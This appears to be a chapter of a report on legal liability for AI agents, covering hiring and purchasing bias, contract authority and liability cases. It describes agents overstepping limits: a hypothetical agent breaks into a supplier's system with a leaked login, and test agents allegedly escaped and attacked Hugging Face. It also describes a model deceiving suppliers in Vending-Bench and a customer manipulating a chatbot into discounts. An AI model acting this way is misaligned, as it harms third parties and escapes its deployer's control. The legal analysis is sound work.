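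Models can also favour applications written by AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own CVs. No law protects people who write their own CVs, so the main harm is to the employer, which passes over better candidates. The preference could still have a disparate impact if, say, older applicants use AI less.

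All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The bias changed with the type of model and even with the wording of the prompt, so an employer cannot infer from these results which way its current agent is biased.

### Experiments on purchasing

Factors unrelated to a product's value can sway shopping agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop called ACES and had agents choose from pages of similar products. They shuffled the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. All the models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. The models also avoided products labelled as sponsored and favoured those the platform endorsed.

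Some of the agents' preferences were sensible, such as those for lower prices and better ratings, although models differed sharply in how much weight they gave price and ratings. Sellers could also exploit the agents. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to AI buyers, sometimes greatly increased its share of sales.

When an agent negotiates by message, an offer's position matters less, but its timing can matter more. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market where customers' agents contacted businesses' agents and chose between their offers. The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome when they had ideal search results, but did worse as the number of options grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering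 better quality.

For the retailer, such a bias could cost more than its refund errors. If its agent places 20 stock orders a month, averaging $12,000 each, and accepts the first quote when waiting for the others would have saved 5%, the retailer loses $12,000 a month, though no single order looks wrong. The retailer could test for this bias by showing the agent the same quotes in a different order, and could remove the advantage of speed by collecting all the quotes before the agent sees any.

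### What autonomy adds

Human recruiters are biased too, but their biases differ, whereas an agent applies the same bias to every application. If several employers use the same model, that bias can be repeated across the job market. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of success with each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the applicant has an 89% chance of succeeding with at least one. If all ten use identical screening that always gives the same answer, the chance stays at 20%. In practice, the chance falls between these extremes because employers configure their tools differently.

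Small disparities can also compound when an agent handles several stages of hiring. If it screens applications, scores a test and chooses whom to interview, and women's pass rate at each stage is 0.85 times men's, each stage meets the four-fifths rule. Across all three stages, however, the ratio is 0.61, which does not.

Few people may be able to notice bias in an AI tool's hiring decisions. Sellers cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells CV-writing tools, in which half of employers said that their AI tools rejected up to 50% of applications before any human review. "Up to 50%" could mean very few, but a recruiter who never sees the rejected applications cannot spot a pattern in them. Applicants cannot spot one either, since each knows only their own result.

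An agent is much easier to test for bias than a manager. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires companies to keep the relevant records. An employer can run 500 old applications through the agent again with only the names changed, a test that any recruiter would notice. The employer can then change the agent's instructions and repeat the test.

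Changing only the names on CVs will miss some biases. Mobley's CV listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so it would have hinted at his age, race and sex under any name. A better test would also vary graduation years, colleges and employment gaps. To compare actual selection rates, an employer needs to know which groups its applicants belong to. Even extensive records may lack this information, as the missing age data in the Workday case shows.

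Testing also creates legal risk, because a company that finds a ratio of 0.70 and keeps using the agent has created evidence that it knew about the disparity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing, but does not make it safe to stop. If a company does not test, a plaintiffs' expert may still calculate the disparity from the agent's logs and present it in court.

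## When an agent's act binds the company

If the retailer's agent orders heaters or promises a refund, the supplier or customer may want to enforce the order or promise. Whether it binds the retailer depends on the agent's authority. Courts mostly apply rules that judges and legislators developed for human employees and simpler machines.

### Why software is not an agent in law

A retailer's purchasing manager who signs an order for heaters is an agent in the legal sense, so the contract is between the supplier and the retailer, the manager's principal. If the manager had no power to sign, the supplier can often recover its loss from the manager personally.

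An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot take the manager's place in law. If the agent places the order and the retailer is not bound, the supplier has no employee to sue instead. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality" in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting.

The software's acts can still bind the company that uses it. A court can apply the rules on employees' authority by analogy, or it can treat the software's messages as the company's own.

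### Actual and apparent authority

Actual authority is power that the principal has given the agent, either explicitly or by assigning a job that normally includes it. The retailer's written instructions give its agent the equivalent of actual authority to pay refunds of up to $200.

Apparent authority exists when the principal's conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has a power, even if the principal has privately forbidden its use. A shop that puts a clerk behind the returns desk is usually bound by the returns the clerk accepts, even if it secretly told the clerk to refuse them. The belief has to come from the principal's conduct, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

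Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, applies these rules to customer-service chatbots. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that presents a chatbot as its customer service leads customers to believe that the chatbot speaks for it.
2. Customers cannot check whether a promise is within the chatbot's instructions.
3. The company chooses and supervises the chatbot, so it is in the best position to prevent errors.
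4. Therefore the company should have to keep the chatbot's promises.

The first premise is convincing for anything a service desk normally handles, but less so for unusual concessions. The second is true, but some promises are suspicious enough that a customer should doubt them anyway. The third is a good reason to make the company pay for losses its chatbot causes. It does not show that the company should have to keep the chatbot's promise, because having to compensate customers who relied on that promise would also give the company a reason to prevent errors.

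Hinojosa's own example is a hard case for the argument. In an unverified Reddit post from February 2026, the owner of a small British business wrote that a customer had spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer increasingly large discounts, up to 80%. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The discount code did not work, so the customer paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who has to spend an hour persuading a chatbot to give a discount has good reason to doubt that the business agreed to it.

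### Software as the company's own voice

If a court treats the chatbot's message as the company's own, like a letter or a price tag, the company cannot argue that the chatbot lacked authority. To avoid being bound, it has to show that the message was not a firm offer or that the other side knew it was a mistake.

The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman traces this approach through several older cases. In one, a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer issued, reasoning that a computer only follows its programmers' directions. That reasoning applies poorly to a language model, because nobody directs each of its answers. A stronger reason for the same result is that the company chose to deal with customers through the software and benefits from it.

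The table applies each approach to a promise by the retailer's agent to refund $600.

| Approach | What the court asks | The $600 promise |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Did the retailer give the agent this power? | No, its instructions stop at $200 |
| Apparent authority | Did the retailer's conduct make the customer reasonably believe that it had? | Probably, if the item cost $600 |
| The company's own message | What would a reasonable customer take the message to mean? | That the retailer will pay $600 |

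The last two approaches will usually produce the same result, because both protect customers who reasonably believe the promise but not those who know better.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

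Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto, then a return ticket, and applied for the discount within a week of the first purchase. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

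Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

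Rivers calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt received roughly what the chatbot had promised, but Rivers did not decide that the promise was a contract. Contract law came up only in Air Canada's defence, which failed because the airline did not produce the terms it was relying on.

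Careful testing of a chatbot may defeat a claim of negligence, but it is no defence to a claim for breach of contract. Sookman notes that Air Canada offered no evidence about the nature of its chatbot, and might have tried to show that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully.

The decision is also a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the airline's chatbot did not use AI. If so, the case shows that a company is responsible for its website, but gives little guidance on software that generates its own answers.

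### The US rule on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has enacted, directly addresses contracts made by machines. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which covers both a simple ordering system and an AI agent.

Under Section 14, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also form one with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that they know will complete the purchase.

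The section removes only one objection, that no human agreed to the deal at the time. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake undoes the contract. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

The Act's rule on errors helps a company's customers more than the company. Suppose a customer dealing with the retailer's agent types 10 kettles instead of 1. The customer can cancel if the agent gave no opportunity to correct the error, provided the customer reports it promptly, returns the goods and has not used them. The retailer does not have the same right when its own agent makes that error. It must rely on the general law of mistake, unless the two sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only the other side failed to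 follow it.

Some statutes place the risk on the company more explicitly. Under Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011), a party that uses an electronic agent is bound by the resulting terms, whether or not it reviewed them. The other party is not bound by the contract if it had no chance to review the terms beforehand.

### The UN model law

UNCITRAL's model law, which the UN General Assembly recommended to states in December 2024, has no legal force until a country enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth text is meant to help countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent model laws, including this one.

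The model law expressly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The retailer's orders would normally be attributed to the retailer, not the developer. Liability is a separate question governed by other law.

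Article 8, an optional provision, gives the company a defense that the US Act lacks. The other party cannot rely on a system's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The defense may fail if the company's agent has made similar errors before, and it will fail if the error looked like a normal order.

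### Quoine v. B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts that programs had made at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed about 98% of the standing orders that kept the market active. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program accordingly. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.

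By April 19, few orders were left. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from a trading firm, B2C2, whose program normally based its prices on other orders. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

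Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, since the exchange's terms described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake about a fundamental term can undo a contract if the other party knew of it. If the other party merely should have known, the mistake can undo the contract only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

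Neither program could know anything in the legal sense, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges chose that of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or had reason to know, when he set the fallback price that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The majority accepted this finding and upheld the trades.

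They also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. Otherwise, a trader could discover an error and safely let the program exploit it.

In the majority's view, the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, but they had not been mistaken about a term of the contract, because both sides' programs had worked as designed. This was another reason for rejecting Quoine's defence.

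Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed the cancellation because the trades were easy to reverse and no outsider had relied on them.

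The judges disagreed about what the parties had accepted when they chose to trade by program. The majority thought they had accepted whatever trades the programs made, because they had not negotiated a right to review the results. Mance did not think they had accepted the risk of an obvious malfunction.

### Knowledge when nobody programmed the decision

The majority's test was for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so a court could ask him why. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count when such a system makes the contract.

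Suppose a fault in the supplier's pricing software lists $30 heaters at $3, and the retailer's agent orders 400 of them for $1,200. The supplier refuses to deliver, arguing that the retailer must have known the price was wrong. The people who trained the model have never heard of the supplier, and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions only told it to find good prices. If a court looks for a programmer who foresaw the mistake, it won't find one, and the contract will stand however low the price.

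The agent's log could make this result look worse. Suppose the agent wrote that the price was probably an error and that it should order before the supplier corrected it. If an employee read the note before the order went out, the retailer knew about the likely error. If nobody did, the programmer test would still favour the retailer, which would give companies a reason not to read their agents' logs. A court could treat the log as the company's knowledge, as it often does with an employee's knowledge, but that would mean treating software like a person.

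The programmer test still works when a person's choice explains the purchase. If the retailer had told its agent to look for pricing errors and buy before sellers noticed, the instruction would be good evidence of both knowledge and intent. Mance's test is more suitable for other cases because it doesn't require anyone to identify a person whose knowledge or intent explains the order. But it makes contracts less certain, because a price of $3 might be a clearance offer, and a supplier that regrets a genuine sale could claim that the price was an obvious error.

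UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it to use. It left the rule out, so judges will have to decide which facts count.

### Too many heaters and a forbidden refund

The retailer whose agent ordered 4,000 heaters instead of 400 wants to escape the contract. Suppose its agreement with the supplier reserves orders above $50,000 for the purchasing manager. The order came to $120,000, so the agent had no actual authority to place it. The supplier had agreed to the limit, so it could hardly have believed that the agent had authority. The retailer would probably win, even though the supplier's website accepted the order.

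Without that clause, the retailer's position is much weaker. The order came through the login the retailer had given the agent, and under section 14 the retailer can't avoid the contract merely because no employee saw the order. It would have to argue that the order was a mistake. US courts generally release a party from its own mistake only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

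The supplier's catalogue change, which turned one unit into a case of ten, could therefore decide the dispute. If the supplier never announced the change and the retailer had never bought more than 500 heaters at once, the retailer has a good argument against paying. If the supplier announced it and the retailer sometimes placed large orders, the retailer will probably have to pay.

The Quoine majority's approach would be worse for the retailer if the supplier's website accepted the order automatically. If a supplier's employee noticed the strange quantity an hour later, that would not help the retailer, because the contract would already exist. Under Mance's approach, the retailer might still be able to cancel if the heaters had not left the warehouse.

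The forbidden $600 refund is more likely to bind the retailer, because refunds are a normal part of customer service. Timing also matters, because a promise is generally enforceable as a contract only if the other side gives something in return. If the agent promised a customer a full refund on a $600 sofa before the sale, the promise may be part of the contract. A customer who bought the sofa because of a false statement about returns could also claim misrepresentation, as Moffatt did.

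If the customer already owned the sofa, a bare promise of money may not be enforceable. The promise is more likely to bind the retailer if the customer agreed to drop a complaint in exchange, or reasonably relied on it by paying $80 to ship the sofa back. A customer who got the promise by sending the agent a fake approval from a manager could not enforce it.

Hinojosa argues that companies should not be able to escape their chatbots' promises with boilerplate disclaimers. A general warning that the agent can make mistakes would do little to protect the retailer, because customers cannot tell from it which promises to doubt. A clear notice beside the chat window that only an employee can approve refunds above $200 should help much more, because a customer who has read it cannot reasonably assume that the agent can grant a $600 refund.

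## Who is liable when an agent harms someone else

An agent can harm people who have no contract with its deployer, or harm a trading partner in a way their contract does not cover. Suppose the retailer's agent needs 400 heaters, but the supplier has promised all its stock to other shops. The agent finds a login that a supplier employee forwarded to a shared mailbox by mistake. It uses the login to enter the supplier's stock system and cancels the other shops' orders. The supplier loses $80,000 in sales and repair costs before anyone at the retailer knows what the agent has done.

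The supplier cannot sue the agent, so it needs legal grounds for making the retailer or a developer pay. There are four main grounds, and the agent's autonomy complicates each in a different way.

| Route | What the supplier must prove | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A careless act by someone with a duty of care, which caused a foreseeable kind of loss | Showing that a precaution would have stopped an unpredictable act |
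| Vicarious liability | A wrong by an employee, closely connected with the job | Software is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong |
| Product liability | A defect that caused a type of damage the law covers | Software may not count as a product, and a rare error may not be a defect |
| Computer-access law | Intentional access to a computer without authorisation | No person decided to break in |

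### Negligence

Some US courts judge carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Keeping the agent out of the shared mailbox might have cost the retailer $1,500 a year in staff time. If the chance of such a break-in was 1% a year, the expected loss was $800, and the retailer was not careless by this measure. If the chance was 5%, the expected loss was $4,000, and the retailer was careless. English courts weigh the same factors without a formula.

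The supplier would struggle to prove either percentage, because public lists of incidents don't give a failure rate. The retailer's logs may be better evidence, for example if they show the agent had tried stray passwords before.

The retailer must also have been able to foresee the kind of harm, though not exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered burns when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The explosion was unusual, but burns were an obvious danger of the lamps, so the claim succeeded. Blycha and colleagues, who cite the case, argue that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot use it as an excuse.

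Their argument is persuasive when applied to a retailer that has read about PocketOS, whose agent also used a credential it found in an unrelated file. But the result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm, because it is easy to foresee that an agent will misuse a password it finds, and harder to foresee that it will cancel other shops' orders inside a supplier's system.

Next, the supplier has to prove causation, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened but for the retailer's carelessness. With a human buyer, a court can only guess what a clearer instruction would have changed. With an agent, experts can run the experiment. Suppose they rerun the job 100 times on a copy of the systems, and the agent breaks in 12 times. With an added instruction never to use a password it was not given, it breaks in 3 times. If the instruction never provokes a break-in that would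 not otherwise have happened, then:

chance that the instruction would have prevented the loss = 1 − (3 ÷ 12) = 75%

Civil courts require more than 50%, so the supplier would succeed on this point. If the instruction had only reduced the break-ins from 12 to 8, the figure would be 33% and the claim would fail, even though the retailer was careless. A claim can therefore succeed only if the precaution more than halves the risk. Courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about exposure to toxic substances.

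The experiment needs the same model, instructions and data, which the retailer and the developers hold. By the time of a trial, the developer may have withdrawn the model.

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much more readily than their profits, which is another obstacle to claims, however autonomous the agent. A claimant can rarely recover purely financial loss without a special relationship with the defendant, such as the one between Air Canada and the customer who relied on its chatbot. The supplier might recover the cost of repairing its records, if the court treats altered data as damaged property, but not its lost sales. Since most of the harm that business agents cause is financial, this rule may defeat more claims than the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour.

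### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on unintended harm from AI. It concluded that existing law can generally deal with such harm and that England does not need a separate liability regime for AI. The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

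The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce found three features legally important, whatever the underlying technology: an unpredictable link between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and users' limited control over the results.

Careless users are the most likely defendants in a negligence claim. Developers of tools for a specific task may often owe a duty of care too. Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability if the harm comes from a use that they could not foresee or that someone else failed to test. In the stolen login example, the supplier therefore has its strongest claim against the retailer, which chose the agent's task and gave it access to the mailbox. The supplier could plausibly also sue the vendor that built the purchasing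 agent, especially if the vendor knew that the agent tended to try any password it found.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) treats an agent's own acts differently from misuse by an outsider. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) cites the Taskforce's example of a knife manufacturer, which knows that someone could use its knife in a crime but is not generally liable, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI developer or deployer has a similar defence against claims over misuse, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or the company should have prevented the misuse and did not.

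When the AI acts autonomously, there is no criminal to blame, and the Taskforce considers it highly likely that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The cause of an agent's action can therefore determine who is liable. If the agent used the login to finish its job, the retailer is probably liable. If a stranger's email tricked the agent into using the login, the retailer could argue that the stranger's decision broke the chain of causation, and the supplier would answer that the retailer should have expected such emails.

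If an agent lies to someone, that person can win a claim for deceit only if the developer or user intended the false statement, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. When a model in Vending-Bench told suppliers it was paying less than it was, no person had chosen the lie. A real supplier might struggle to prove deceit the first time this happened, but a company that found such lies in its logs and kept the agent running would look reckless.

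A firm cannot avoid all liability by keeping agents out of its business, because professionals can also be liable for failing to use AI that a competent colleague would have used.

### Vicarious liability

If a human buyer at the retailer had used the stray login, the supplier would probably not have to prove that the retailer was careless. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in close connection with their jobs, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, controls the risk and can spread the cost over its business.

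The Taskforce concluded that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts, because a system without legal personality cannot commit a wrong that someone else could be liable for. The retailer is still vicariously liable for an employee who sets up or uses the agent carelessly, and in most realistic cases there is such an employee, since someone gave the agent its access. But if the setup was reasonable and the agent broke in anyway, the supplier bears a loss that it could have recovered from the retailer if an employee had done the same thing. Replacing an employee with an agent can therefore reduce a company's liability for the same conduct.

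That result is hard to defend, because the reasons for holding an employer liable apply equally to an agent's deployer. The retailer profits from the agent's work and is better placed than the supplier to limit its access. The difficulty is finding a test of wrongful conduct, since a court can decide whether an employee was dishonest or careless, but software is neither. A court could ask whether the act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it. The UK's consumer law guidance already compares an agent's conduct with an employee's, which suggests the comparison is workable.

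English law partly fills the gap with non-delegable duties, which a company still owes after handing the work to someone else. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients, but these duties arise only in certain relationships, and an ordinary supplier is unlikely to have that kind of relationship with its customer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists the treatment of non-delegable duties among the main additions to the Taskforce's final text.

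### Product liability in Britain and the EU

Product liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it on producers. The Taskforce concluded that the Act generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, so it excludes most standalone software. If no one is at fault, the Taskforce said, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning that the victim bears it. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether product liability should cover software.

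The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems, regardless of how the developer supplies them. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) presents the UK and EU approaches as different philosophies of regulation.

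A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Article 7(2) requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable uses and the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. It is still hard to say whether an agent that works correctly 9,999 times and then does damage is defective. Nobody would accept brakes that failed once in 10,000 uses, but people do accept occasional errors from translation software. A court will have to decide whether an agent is more like the brakes or the software, and the answer may depend on what the developer promised in its advertising.

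The directive also makes proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

Although the directive covers software, it excludes some of the harm that business agents can cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used purely for work. A customer might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs. The supplier could not recover any of its $80,000 loss, and a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejected would have no claim either. The usual defendant is the developer, so the directive has little effect on a retailer that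 only uses an agent.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Anyone suing a deployer in the EU must still rely mainly on national rules about fault, which differ between countries.

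### American rules on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law would rule out the argument the tribunal took Air Canada to be making about its chatbot.

AB 316 does not create a new right to sue. The supplier would still have to prove negligence or another wrong, and the retailer could still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame the supplier for leaking its own password. A company may try to revive the forbidden defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. It can make that argument, but only on the basis of what people knew and could have done, so it cannot win merely by pointing to the agent's independence.

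US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under strict liability law. Florida is testing the question in a lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed on June 1, 2026, that includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns a chatbot, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help people harmed by agents built on similar models bring strict liability claims.

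The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would set a broader rule by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If enacted, it could shift losses from deployers to developers, whereas under the English approach liability falls first on the careless user.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Laws against hacking seem to fit an agent that enters someone else's system, but they were written with human intruders in mind. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out, a claimant must prove that the defendant:

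1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. without authorisation, or beyond what it allowed
3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a computer that the Act protects
5. causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop on the user's instructions. Amazon objected that the agent did this without identifying itself as AI and in violation of Amazon's terms. On March 9, 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access even if its customers had.

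The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue as one that no earlier decision had settled. The court ruled that Amazon would probably fail at the first element because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

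The ruling depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. Facebook won an earlier case against Power Ventures, whose own systems caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform. Cooley warns that a developer with more control over its agent, or whose servers contact a website directly, could still be the one gaining access.

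The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, and whether Amazon could enforce its terms against its own customers. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves those users. This matters to companies because a business that sends an agent to someone else's website is in the same position as those users.

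MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation is unproven, and the case continues. Constantin writes that Amazon is now relying on contract law rather than hacking law. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, it would also undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling.

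The Assistant did what its users asked, so the court did not have to consider an agent that breaks in on its own initiative. Judge John Hinderaker raised that problem at the hearing when he asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (quoted by Stockopedia). If the retailer counts as having accessed the supplier's system, the supplier has to show that the retailer did so intentionally, even though nobody at the retailer knew about the access. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the same reason for doubting that OpenAI or Anthropic violated the Act when their agents entered other organisations' systems during tests. The retailer's position would be much worse if it had told the agent to use any login it could find, or had discovered one break-in and let the agent continue.

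### California v. OpenAI

California is trying to hold OpenAI responsible for an agent break-in without relying on the CFAA. On November 16, 2026, it sued the company in San Francisco because agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

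The state is suing under California's laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. Blycha and colleagues report that the unfair competition claim covers misleading statements about safety, inadequate safeguards, and causing or allowing agents to gain unauthorised access to others' systems. Because the claim includes "allowing" such access, the state could win it without proving that a person at OpenAI decided to attack anyone.

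Foreseeability will probably be central. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and cites OpenAI's warnings, over nearly a decade, about AI-powered cyberattacks. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company's safety research can therefore become evidence that it knew the risk. So can a deployer's risk assessment if the deployer ignores it, although a deployer that skips the assessment is unlikely to look more careful in court.

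*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. These are all allegations in a case less than three weeks old. Even a complete victory for the state would give little guidance on how to divide liability between a developer and a deployer, because OpenAI both made the models and ran the agents. The state is asking for penalties and court orders, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for damages.

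### Directors and regulated firms

Directors owe their company duties of care, so the company or its shareholders can sue them if they fail to oversee a serious risk, but the injured supplier usually cannot. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a shareholder's claim against the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors similarly need to know which agents their company runs, including those that staff use without approval. The comparison is strongest for a company whose main business depends on agents, as an ice cream maker's depends on safe food.

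Regulators can also act against the firms they oversee, even if no victim sues. In *ASIC v RI Advice Group* (2022), an Australian court found that a licensed financial firm had broken its licence duties by managing cyber risk inadequately. A bank or insurer that gave an agent unrestricted access to client accounts could face a similar case.

### The argument for a legal attribution gap

Blycha and colleagues believe that these laws leave a "legal attribution gap". They write that for every act by an agent, the law must be able to determine which person is behind it, what authority and legal capacity that person has, what rights and obligations result, whether anyone can enforce them, and who pays for any harm. They draw on the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who argues that the main methods of governing human agents have no simple equivalents for AI agents.

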